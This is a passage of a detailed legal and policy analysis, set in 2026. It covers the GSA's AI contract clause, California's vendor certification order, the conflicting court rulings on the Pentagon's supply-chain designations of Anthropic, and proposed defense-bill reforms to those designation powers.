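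GSA made the government's license much narrower by replacing "any lawful Government purpose" with "the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. But it kept the ban on refusals based on vendor policy. Under these terms, an agency that bought a model to sort benefit claims could not use it to track protesters, and the vendor could not refuse to process a particular kind of claim. Limits on use would have to go into the scope of work, which the agency and the prime contractor negotiate without the developer.

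| | March draft | June version |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems | Language models that process government data, with exceptions |
| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope of the contract or order |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Barred, but no retraining required | Same |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for U.S. companies; adversary governments may not control core components; incidental foreign parts allowed |
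| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all "service providers" | Four roles with companion clauses, or signed attestations |
| Human review of government data | Only when strictly necessary | Technical controls that keep data unreadable to staff |
| Trade secrets | Vendor supplies existing documents in confidence | No duty to disclose source code or model weights |
| Bias terms | Must not intentionally encode partisan judgments | Same, and names training data and system prompts |
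| Cost of removal after termination | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped, after written notice and a chance to correct the problem |

### What each company in the chain would promise

In the earlier example, an agency hires an integrator to analyze documents, and the integrator rents a developer's model through a cloud reseller. If the agency ordered through a GSA contract, the June clause would apply, because the model does the main work and reads government documents.

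The integrator would sign the full clause. It would grant the license, accept the government's ownership of the data and certify at the end that it had deleted everything. It would have to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model or any company in the supply chain, and report within 72 hours any known breach by those companies. It would also be responsible for how it configured the model, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's question) and the reference files the model searches.

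The reseller runs the model on its own servers, so it would probably count as a system operator, and perhaps as a service provider too. It would have to promise that its staff could not read the agency's documents, that the data would stay in authorized facilities and that its logs would not capture the contents.

The developer would promise not to train on the documents and not to embed partisan judgments in the model through its choice of training data or later fine-tuning. It would also have to accept that its usage policy was no ground for refusing a task. The integrator could meet its notice duties only if the developer gave it timely warning of changes, including changes made to comply with a foreign law. A developer that sells one model worldwide would have to tell its federal customers 30 days before adjusting that model for Europe.

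As an alternative to these contract amendments, GSA offered to let the reseller and the developer sign attestations that they had met the requirements. Signing would be easier than rewriting a distribution agreement, but a company that knowingly signed a false attestation could be liable under the False Claims Act.

If the developer declined to sign, the integrator would have to find another model or give up the order. BSA, a software trade group, told GSA that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. An integrator that rents its model from one of a few very large developers has little power to set terms.

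The developer would also have a legal argument for declining, because GSA's companion clauses are not on the FAR's list for commercial subcontracts. GSA could cite Trump's order on "woke AI" to justify its bias terms, but it would have a harder time finding a law or executive order that supports the ban on refusals.

### From the comments to the October clause

*GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (Robles, 2026) reports that contractors considered the June version better but still in need of work. The PSC (2026), which represents companies that sell services to the government, welcomed the narrower license but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may never hear of the contractors that use their models.

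*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles". Bruce Andrews of Nvidia proposed that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia would benefit from that principle because it publishes open models, but the principle also solves a real problem, since only a company that holds government data can leak it.

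GSA largely adopted the idea. It issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, which lets an agency's buyers use new wording before formal rulemaking. Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the clause now flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the subcontractor must also help design, develop, deploy or operate the model. GSA removed the definitions of the four roles.

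The clause applies to a developer that hosts the model and receives the agency's documents. A developer that only gives the reseller a copy of the model to run, and never sees a prompt, probably has no duties under the clause. The integrator must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours.

GSA softened several other terms:

- The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies it. The March draft would have made contractors disclose those tools, and most of the government's leverage over AI companies probably lies there.
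- The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately.
- The cost of removing a system after a termination for cause cannot exceed 25 percent of the affected order.
- Contractors need not pass the foreign-control terms down for fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Models that publish only their weights get no such exception.

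The government's position improved in one respect. It may now suspend a model "at any time", whereas the June version allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. The clause still requires seven-day notice of weakened guardrails, lets the government test for safety, and overrides conflicting commercial terms. It probably still bans refusals too, since Will's account of the changes does not mention the ban's removal.

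A GSA spokesperson said the changes reduced duplicate compliance work and made the clause more workable for commercial sellers. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

The clause took effect on October 19, and contracting officers can choose to add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in the November 6 update of its catalog contracts. On November 27, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) still described formal rulemaking as a future step. It advised private companies to copy the terms that give a buyer access to a new model and the right to test it before the old one is withdrawn. If they do, those terms could spread without any flow-down requirement.

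### California's vendor certification

On March 30, 2026, while GSA was still taking comments on its first draft, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on the AI that the state buys. It gave state departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against harms including illegal content, harmful bias, and civil rights violations such as unlawful surveillance. A policy against surveillance could therefore help a company sell to California, while GSA's draft would have stopped the company from applying the same policy to a federal agency.

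The two approaches do not directly conflict, because each government sets terms only for its own purchases. A developer could sell California a model with all its filters and sell federal agencies a version without some of them, much as Anthropic offered Claude Gov alongside its commercial models. Large developers can afford to maintain two versions more easily than small ones.

Newsom's order also told state officials to make their own assessment when the federal government designates a company a supply chain risk. If they find the designation improper, departments can keep buying from the company. The Pentagon's designations of Anthropic do not bind state agencies, but a cautious purchasing officer might treat them as a warning, as many private companies did. Under the order, such officers can rely on the state's assessment instead.

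The certification depends on vendors' own statements, and a later governor could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Johnson's order. The recommendations bind no vendor until the state writes them into its contracts. Still, the idea of considering safeguards when buying AI has moved from Washington, where the Biden memo encouraged it in 2024, to a state government.

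## The two court rulings on the Anthropic designations

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under Section 4713, the broader of the two statutes the Pentagon used. Its challenges to the Section 3252 designation and to the February 27 posts by Trump and Hegseth went to Judge Rita Lin in the federal trial court for northern California.

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled that the designation and the orders in both posts were unlawful. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 exclusion by two votes to one. The judges considered many of the same events but disagreed, partly because the statutes differ and partly because they drew different conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted.

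### Lin on retaliation for speech

Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, decided the case without a trial because she found no real dispute about the important facts. Her ruling began with the First Amendment. To prove retaliation in that court, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

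The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a disagreement over contract terms. Lin answered that contract negotiations can raise matters of great public concern, as the Supreme Court held about public employee unions in *Janus* (2018). Amodei had been arguing in public about how far the government should go in using AI, a much larger subject than one contract. Lin also cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships.

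Lin relied on what officials had written as evidence of motive. In his post, which came the day after Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in his memo that the company's risk level had risen partly because of its statements to the press. Nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

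The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not merely that it could have. It argued that a private refusal would have led to the same risk assessment. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the two limits on Claude had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for classified work and praised the model. Second, the government had said in another filing that it feared secret changes to future models regardless of its contract rights. Lin took this as a concession that signing the contract would not have protected Anthropic.

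The second reason is the weakest step in Lin's argument. On February 24, Hegseth had told Anthropic that he would designate it if it did not accept all lawful uses, so it could have avoided designation by signing. Her stronger point is that Michael kept negotiating, with apparent optimism, until March 4. If the refusal had made Anthropic an intolerable risk, the Pentagon would have had little reason to keep trying for a deal. Lin concluded that officials punished the company for its public stance while continuing to negotiate with it in private.

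Courts give the government more latitude when it manages its own employees and contractors, under a balancing test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had done far more than end a contract, barring Anthropic from every agency and telling private companies not to deal with it. She added that Anthropic would win under *Pickering* too, since those measures went far beyond a response to a hypothetical risk of sabotage. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer declined to answer yes or no.

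### Lin on notice

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes away certain interests. Damage to a company's reputation triggers this requirement only if the company also loses something it had a legal right to, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the D.C. Circuit applied this rule in *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense* to a company that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered the same kind of loss.

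The government can act first and hear the company later if it has an urgent reason, such as the risk that a suspected terrorist group will move its money. Lin found no urgency here. Anthropic could not reach the models already running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon decided when to install new ones. Secrecy did not prevent the government from hearing Anthropic first either, because the government later filed its whole record on the public docket.

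Earlier notice would also have let Anthropic's technical staff send a letter correcting the memo's mistaken claim that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often skip advance notice under Section 3252, because many targets will be foreign companies without due process rights or because the danger will be urgent. Anthropic, however, was an American company with substantial federal business.

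### Lin on what Section 3252 requires

Section 3252 applies only to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Michael's memo reasoned that Anthropic's "operational veto" met this definition. Lin held that the law is about covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not covert. She cited the Pentagon's 2012 instructions, which described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

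Lin also observed that many suppliers of defense software could hide something in an update. On the government's reading, the Secretary could designate any of them after a tense negotiation, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would mean nothing. She did not rule that an American company can never be an adversary, so a domestic company that planned sabotage could still be excluded.

Hegseth signed the required finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered an alternative. The obvious one was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude. Hegseth's six letters to congressional committees were identical and omitted the required discussion of alternatives.

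The government replied that ordinary procurement measures could not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael never raised this problem in his memo and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a standard Claude subscription might qualify as one. The government's argument was therefore stronger than she recognized, though it came too late to show what Hegseth had considered in March.

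The Pentagon had also broken its own regulation, which calls for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply chain risk, but nobody had amended the regulation. The government called these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the decision or the procedure, and an independent assessor might have changed Hegseth's mind.

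Finally, she found that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court let an agency reach a conclusion its leaders already favored, but that agency had spent six weeks on its review. The only earlier document in the Pentagon's file was a contractor's background report on Anthropic, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. It contained no evidence of the risks the Pentagon later claimed.

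### The secondary boycott and the remedy

Lin called Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic a secondary boycott, meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with a target. The government had conceded that no statute authorized the ban. It argued that the post announcing the ban had no legal effect because Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order beyond his power.

Lin rejected that argument because it would prevent courts from reviewing an official's most clearly unlawful orders. The post came from the head of the department, took effect at once and allowed no exceptions. She relied partly on a 2003 case in which the D.C. Circuit had reviewed an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding rule.

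Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction and to have the designation and Hegseth's order set aside. The government had asked her to return the matter to the Pentagon and leave the designation in force while officials corrected their mistakes, as the D.C. Circuit had done in *Hesai*. Lin refused because Anthropic did not meet the definition, and the Pentagon could not correct that by redoing its paperwork.

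She also held that eight civilian agencies acted unlawfully when they cut off Claude to follow Trump's post, and that the Pentagon did too when it followed Hegseth. Five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, won on one claim because they had taken only interim steps. Her ruling does not require any agency to use Claude, and agencies may still end their contracts lawfully.

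Anthropic lost outright on one claim, that Trump lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin found that it had not shown a clear violation of the separation of powers. Her ruling against the agencies that carried out his order rested on the order's motive and the lack of any procedure, so a president who gave a neutral reason and followed the ordinary rules might succeed with a similar order.

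### The D.C. Circuit's April order

On March 11, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. Lin granted comparable relief in her own case on March 26, in a 43-page ruling. On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied Anthropic's request in four pages.

The D.C. Circuit judges decided mainly by weighing the harms. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges decide how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The balance favored the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic had presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars,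 so "contained" appears to understate the risk. The judges did agree to hear the case quickly.

National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* argued that the order did not endorse the designation. Henderson took part in the April order and later voted to strike the exclusion down, which supports that view. Katsas and Rao showed their views more clearly at the May argument. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas worried the model "might not work in ways the government wants" and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

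### "Manipulate" without a bad motive

Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined it. The main dispute was over Section 4713's definition of supply chain risk, particularly whether the verbs "manipulate" and "deny" imply a bad motive. Anthropic argued that they do, because Congress was thinking of hostile states and other bad actors.

The majority disagreed and read both verbs neutrally, defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". For the majority, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". These quotations come from *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case and is highly critical of the ruling.

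On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated the model's design, and each refusal denies the user a function. The reading applies even if the developer announced the limit beforehand and the customer signed a contract containing it.

The wording supports the majority, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, which is adding an unwanted function. Extracting data is also on the list, and a person can do that without malice. However, a company that keeps a published restriction in place is not manipulating its product in the usual sense of the word.

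The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's past refusals of government tasks and the dispute over its use in an overseas operation gave "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. One built-in restriction the court mentioned is Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. That refusal is among the most widely accepted AI safeguards, yet a definition that ignores motive has no obvious exemption for it.

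The majority's broad definition no longer rules out ordinary disagreements between a supplier and its customer. That makes the statute's other conditions more important. An exclusion must be necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures must not be reasonably available.

The court gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security assessments, and did not apply the conditions strictly. It concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", reasoning that weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. It therefore let his finding on less intrusive measures stand, although the California record contained no sign that he had compared alternatives.

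### The majority on notice and speech

Section 4713 allows notice after the fact in urgent cases, and Anthropic received its letter the day after Hegseth's determination. The majority held that this satisfied due process because the Pentagon promptly gave Anthropic its reasons and then a fair opportunity to contest them. It treated the lack of earlier notice as harmless.

That conclusion is in tension with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier. In that case, the judges would not presume that a chance to respond before the final decision would have made no difference. One possible distinction is that the Pentagon reconsidered Anthropic's case and in June upheld its decision. But officials who have already announced a "final" decision and ordered a product's removal may be less open to persuasion than those who have not yet decided.

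On the First Amendment, the majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but disagreed with her about what caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which the majority relied on the order of events. The Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through two years of public advocacy and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay, but it acted the day after he refused the "all lawful uses" term.

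The majority inferred that the refusal led to the exclusion. It acknowledged Hegseth's "pungent" language but said such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official acted lawfully. It added that even the post was mainly about the contract term.

This explains the timing well and fits the ultimatum better than Lin's account does. It has more difficulty explaining Michael's memo, a formal document in which officials justified the decision and counted Anthropic's conduct in the press as part of the risk. The February 26 statement was both a contractual refusal and a public criticism, so the timing alone cannot show which provoked Hegseth.

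### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson would have struck down the exclusion because Section 4713 did not authorize it. She therefore did not need to decide whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

She applied the majority's rules of interpretation to the same words and also looked at the law's history. According to CCIA, she concluded that Congress had written the law to deal with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". On this reading, "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the sabotage and malicious tampering listed before it. A company that writes its limits into a contract does not deceive the customer, who can read them before signing.

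Henderson next addressed the consequences of the majority's definition. The statute asks officials to assess the *risk* that someone will manipulate a product. Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable presents "not only a risk but a certainty". Officials would then have no danger to assess and would only have to decide that they disliked a contract term.

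She also warned that the majority's reasoning applies to the vendors that replace Anthropic, because any company that can train a model can also build limits into it, and the Pentagon cannot see inside those vendors' models either. A replacement vendor that later objected to a particular use could therefore face the same finding, and might choose not to object for that reason.

The dissent has to explain why Congress wrote "any person" instead of "adversary". The phrase could extend the law to criminals, hackers and disloyal employees who have no link to a hostile state, without changing the kind of act it covers. A more practical difficulty is that a model's trained-in values could cause it to fail during a mission even if nobody deceived anyone. On Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could not use Section 4713 to prevent that. It could still choose another supplier or negotiate with its contractors,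 but those methods are slower.

### Where the rulings differ, and why

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the reading of Section 3252, so the two courts do not contradict each other on what that statute means. They disagree more about the facts.

| Issue | Lin, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, Section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" | Wording |
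| What conduct counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Controlling or withholding a function, whatever the motive | Wording, though Henderson reads Section 4713 more narrowly |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth never really considered them | His finding stands | Judges' view of the record |
| Who assessed the risk | The wrong official | No ruling that this made the exclusion invalid | A regulation specific to Section 3252 |
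| Notice | Required in advance because nothing was urgent | Prompt notice afterward was enough | Partly wording, partly judges' view of the circumstances |
| Cause of the action | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term | Judges' view of the facts |
| Ban on all commercial dealings | Unlawful | Outside the exclusion under review | Different actions before each court |

The finding on less intrusive measures is the clearest case of judges treating similar evidence differently, because both statutes require it in nearly the same words. Section 3252 also requires discussing the rejected alternatives with Congress, which gave Lin a second ground for her ruling. But a finding without reasoning is equally weak under either statute, and the D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to trust the Secretary than Lin was.

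The retaliation rulings also differ because the courts reviewed different actions. Lin judged the posts as well as the formal designation, and the posts went far beyond any plausible security need. A ban on Claude at the housing finance regulator cannot protect a weapons system, so it is good evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much easier to explain as a security decision. Lin also made the government prove that it would have done the same without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority made Anthropic prove that the speech was the cause.

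These differences explain much of the split, but not all of it. Both courts had Hegseth's post, the February ultimatum and the same sequence of events before them. Lin treated the insults as evidence of what officials wanted, while Katsas and Rao set them aside and focused on the contract dispute.

### The case for the Pentagon

Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor whose analysis of the exclusion statutes appears earlier. Only one, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, supported the government. Joel Thayer, who wrote that brief, summarized its argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), a response to Lin's decision. He argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or attach conditions to a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no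 intention of sabotage.

Thayer accepted that officials cannot end judicial review simply by invoking national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objected to a company becoming embedded in military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can hold a president, but not a software supplier, responsible for how the military fights.

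Eastman (2026) defended the ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. In her view, the court confirmed that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

These are strong arguments for letting the Pentagon choose a different supplier, which neither court tried to prevent, but weaker arguments for the label. An officer planning an operation needs to know whether the software will work, and the Pentagon can address that concern by canceling the contract, without calling an American company a security risk. The best reason to go further is the government's point at the May argument that canceling Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from other companies' products.

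Criticism has also come from the right. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute after Lin's decision, Calvert (2026) argued that officials should not make flimsy security allegations against businesses or attack them on social media.

### The rehearing petition and the Ninth Circuit

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or *en banc* (before the full court). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and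 with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic warns more broadly that American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support of Anthropic later that month, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The officials' support matters somewhat more than a typical supporting brief because people who have run security agencies have little reason to want the Pentagon to lack tools.

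Appeals courts seldom grant full-court rehearing, which requires a majority vote of the active judges. Even so, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are better evidence that the court is willing to step in than of how often it does.

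The dispute over the statute also gives the judges a reason to grant rehearing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. He concedes that legislative history does not settle a case but notes that Supreme Court justices of differing views have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

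If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment. Claude would still be excluded from Pentagon work, because the exclusion has been in force since March and the court refused to suspend it in April. Anthropic would need a new stay or a final victory.

The California case can proceed separately. The government appealed Lin's temporary March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Her August decision has replaced the injunction, and an appeal of it would also go to the Ninth Circuit. If that court upheld her retaliation ruling, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the same officials' motives, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

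Anthropic's petition was still pending in late November, so both rulings remained in place at the start of December 2026. Under Section 4713, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon cannot rely on the Section 3252 designation or forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business. The ruling also bars civilian agencies from using Trump's post as a reason to refuse Claude.

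## Checks on political misuse and proposals to strengthen them

Several legal checks limit officials' power to exclude a supplier. Congress meant most of them to reserve the supply chain powers for real security threats. They also guard against political misuse, in which officials use those powers to punish a company for its views or to win an argument with it.

The two courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic. The dispute is still a useful test of the checks, because a working check should make officials gather evidence, listen to the company or narrow their plans, whether or not the exclusion is justified.

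### How the checks performed in 2026

| Check | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of risk | Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage, which an open contract term is not. The appeals court read Section 4713 to cover a developer's limits whatever its motive. | Held under one statute, gave way under the other |
| Finding on less intrusive measures | Hegseth signed the finding, but the California record contains no sign that he compared alternatives. Lin enforced the requirement, and the appeals court accepted his word. | Weak |
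| Independent risk assessment | The official who was negotiating with Anthropic wrote the assessment, contrary to the Pentagon's own regulation. | Failed, though it helped Anthropic in court later |
| Notice and response | Anthropic received its letters after the decision. The Pentagon reconsidered in June and changed nothing. | Failed |
| Notice to Congress | Hegseth sent six identical letters that left out the required discussion of alternatives. | Failed |
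| Court review | Lin blocked one designation within a month. The other has stayed in force since March. | Worked in part |
| Limits on reach into other business | Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the wider ban, but Hegseth left his post up. | Held in court, failed in the market |

The checks worked worst where officials had to restrain themselves before acting. The Pentagon wrote its risk assessment and findings after Hegseth had announced the decision, so they could only support a choice already made. The courts did better but were slow. Some civilian agencies dropped Claude within hours, while Lin's first injunction came 27 days after the announcement.

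Notice to Congress also failed, because the law requires the letters but sets no penalty for an incomplete one, so the designation took effect anyway. In March, congressional Republicans were staying out of the dispute, though some worried about American competitiveness in AI, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* reports that a House committee voted down an amendment responding to the conflict. One lawmaker complained that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI.

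### Checks the case did not test

A bid protest to the Government Accountability Office can be a fast remedy, since it can often freeze a contract award for up to 100 days without proof that anyone had a bad motive. But Section 4713 bars such protests, and Section 3252 bars them when the secretary limits disclosure. Anthropic also reached much of the Pentagon through other companies, and the office generally hears protests only from actual or prospective bidders. Protests would be more useful against a contract term, because a developer that bids directly could argue that "any lawful use" language restricts competition more than the agency's needs justify.

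Inspectors general can demand documents and interview officials, which would help in a dispute about motive. But neither exclusion statute requires their review, and they usually investigate after the event. They are weakest when the misuse starts with the most senior officials. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

Federal law requires agencies to publish significant procurement rules for comment before they take effect, except in urgent circumstances. The Pentagon instead used internal memos to set its "any lawful use" policy and to remove Claude from contracts. The best evidence on public comment comes from the General Services Administration's AI clause. Companies won changes to its license and flow-down terms, but the ban on refusals based on a vendor's policy appears to have survived. Most of these companies had objected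 on commercial grounds, so public comment may be a better check on expensive terms than on political ones.

Competition among vendors both weakens and strengthens a vendor's position. While Claude had no rival in the Pentagon's classified cloud, it was hard to exclude, but officials also had more reason to fear a supplier's veto. Excluding it became easier as rivals arrived. However, an agency with several good suppliers can drop one whose terms it dislikes without calling it a security risk, and a vendor with many customers can withstand losing the agency. Neither benefit lasts if officials can also frighten away the vendor's private customers.

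### The Senate's rewrite of Section 3252

By June, the mood in Congress had changed. On June 15, Republican Senator Roger Wicker reported the annual defense bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which he chairs. Section 812 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would rewrite Section 3252, the older statute that covers national security systems. It does not mention Anthropic, but several of its terms match what went wrong in March:

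- The secretary must already have tried less intrusive measures. Current law requires only a finding that they are "not reasonably available".
- The Pentagon's general counsel's office must give a legal opinion that the decision meets the statute.
- The secretary must certify to Congress that a supplier or other participant in the supply chain is a "foreign entity of concern" and is responsible for "nefarious, malicious, or concerning actions".
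- The Pentagon's inspector general must review the case and find that the secretary has met every requirement.
- The affected parties get 30 days to address the Pentagon's concerns.
- If the congressional committees do not have a complete notice within five days, the decision has no effect until they do.
- Nobody may invoke a designation "for contract disputes or as a negotiating tool".

The notice rule in Section 812 is unusually strong. Elsewhere in the bill, the committee enforces reporting duties by withholding part of an office's travel budget, a penalty that an angry secretary could easily accept. Under Section 812, the designation would have had no legal force because Hegseth's six letters were incomplete.

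The bill may not give the 30-day window to a company that the Pentagon excludes publicly, because the window appears in a paragraph on what a secretary must do after limiting disclosure. Section 812 also leaves in place the restriction on court review when a secretary limits disclosure. It does not define "foreign entity of concern", and "concerning actions" could mean almost anything. A secretary who kept his reasons secret could therefore interpret both terms broadly with little risk that a judge would overrule him.

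The House committee's bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a Section 1801 with the same title as Section 812, which makes it more likely that some version of the provision will survive. The two chambers were reconciling their bills when the Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sent the committees its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) on October 6. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's version had cleared only the committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026).

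### Other provisions in the defense bills

Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both bills as attempts by lawmakers to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and describes the House as friendlier to industry. Section 803 of the House bill would limit which standard clauses the Pentagon can apply to commercial products, which normally include access to an AI model.

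Sections 1637 and 1646 of the Senate bill deal with competition in AI procurement and with adding alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform. Section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force, the subject of one of Anthropic's two limits. If Congress set a firm rule on that oversight, uses that broke it would fall outside "any lawful use," and the military would have to follow it whichever vendor it used. Officers would answer to Congress instead of a supplier, which would address the Pentagon's main complaint.

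Section 1654 would attach biosecurity requirements to the purchase of some AI models, so it is one of the few pending measures that use procurement for AI safety. Depending on the final terms, winning a contract might require a safeguard like Claude's refusal to help make biological weapons. The D.C. Circuit mentioned that refusal among Claude's restrictions in its ruling against Anthropic, but officials would find it hard to treat a safeguard that Congress required as a supply chain risk.

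Section 811 of the Senate bill would combine the Pentagon's bans on foreign products, including Section 889, into one chapter from 2028. Today the ban on a company's own use of Chinese telecom equipment applies only to prime contractors. The new chapter would extend that ban to subcontractors at every tier, while the ban on relying on someone else's covered equipment would apply only to prime contractors. Companies could rely on their subcontractors' certifications without an audit.

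A ban on contractors' own use of a company's products, applied at every tier, would be a powerful weapon in a political dispute. The proposed chapter limits that danger by covering companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Secretary could still add a company over its "ties" to one of these countries, a loose term that might include an American firm with Chinese investors. The list of covered items includes products and services from companies the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, but it does not include AI models as a category, so the chapter would be a poor tool against an American AI developer.

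### Testing the proposals in both directions

A reform should be one that would have made a difference in 2026, when the failure it responds to occurred. It should also protect a company whose politics are the reverse of Anthropic's. Suppose a later administration favors strict AI safeguards, and a developer publicly declines to add refusals to its model. The Secretary denounces the company as reckless and excludes it under Section 4713 the same week, arguing that a model without refusals is easy for outsiders to manipulate. The appeals court's broad reading of the statute would make that argument more likely to succeed, leaving the company about as exposed as Anthropic was.

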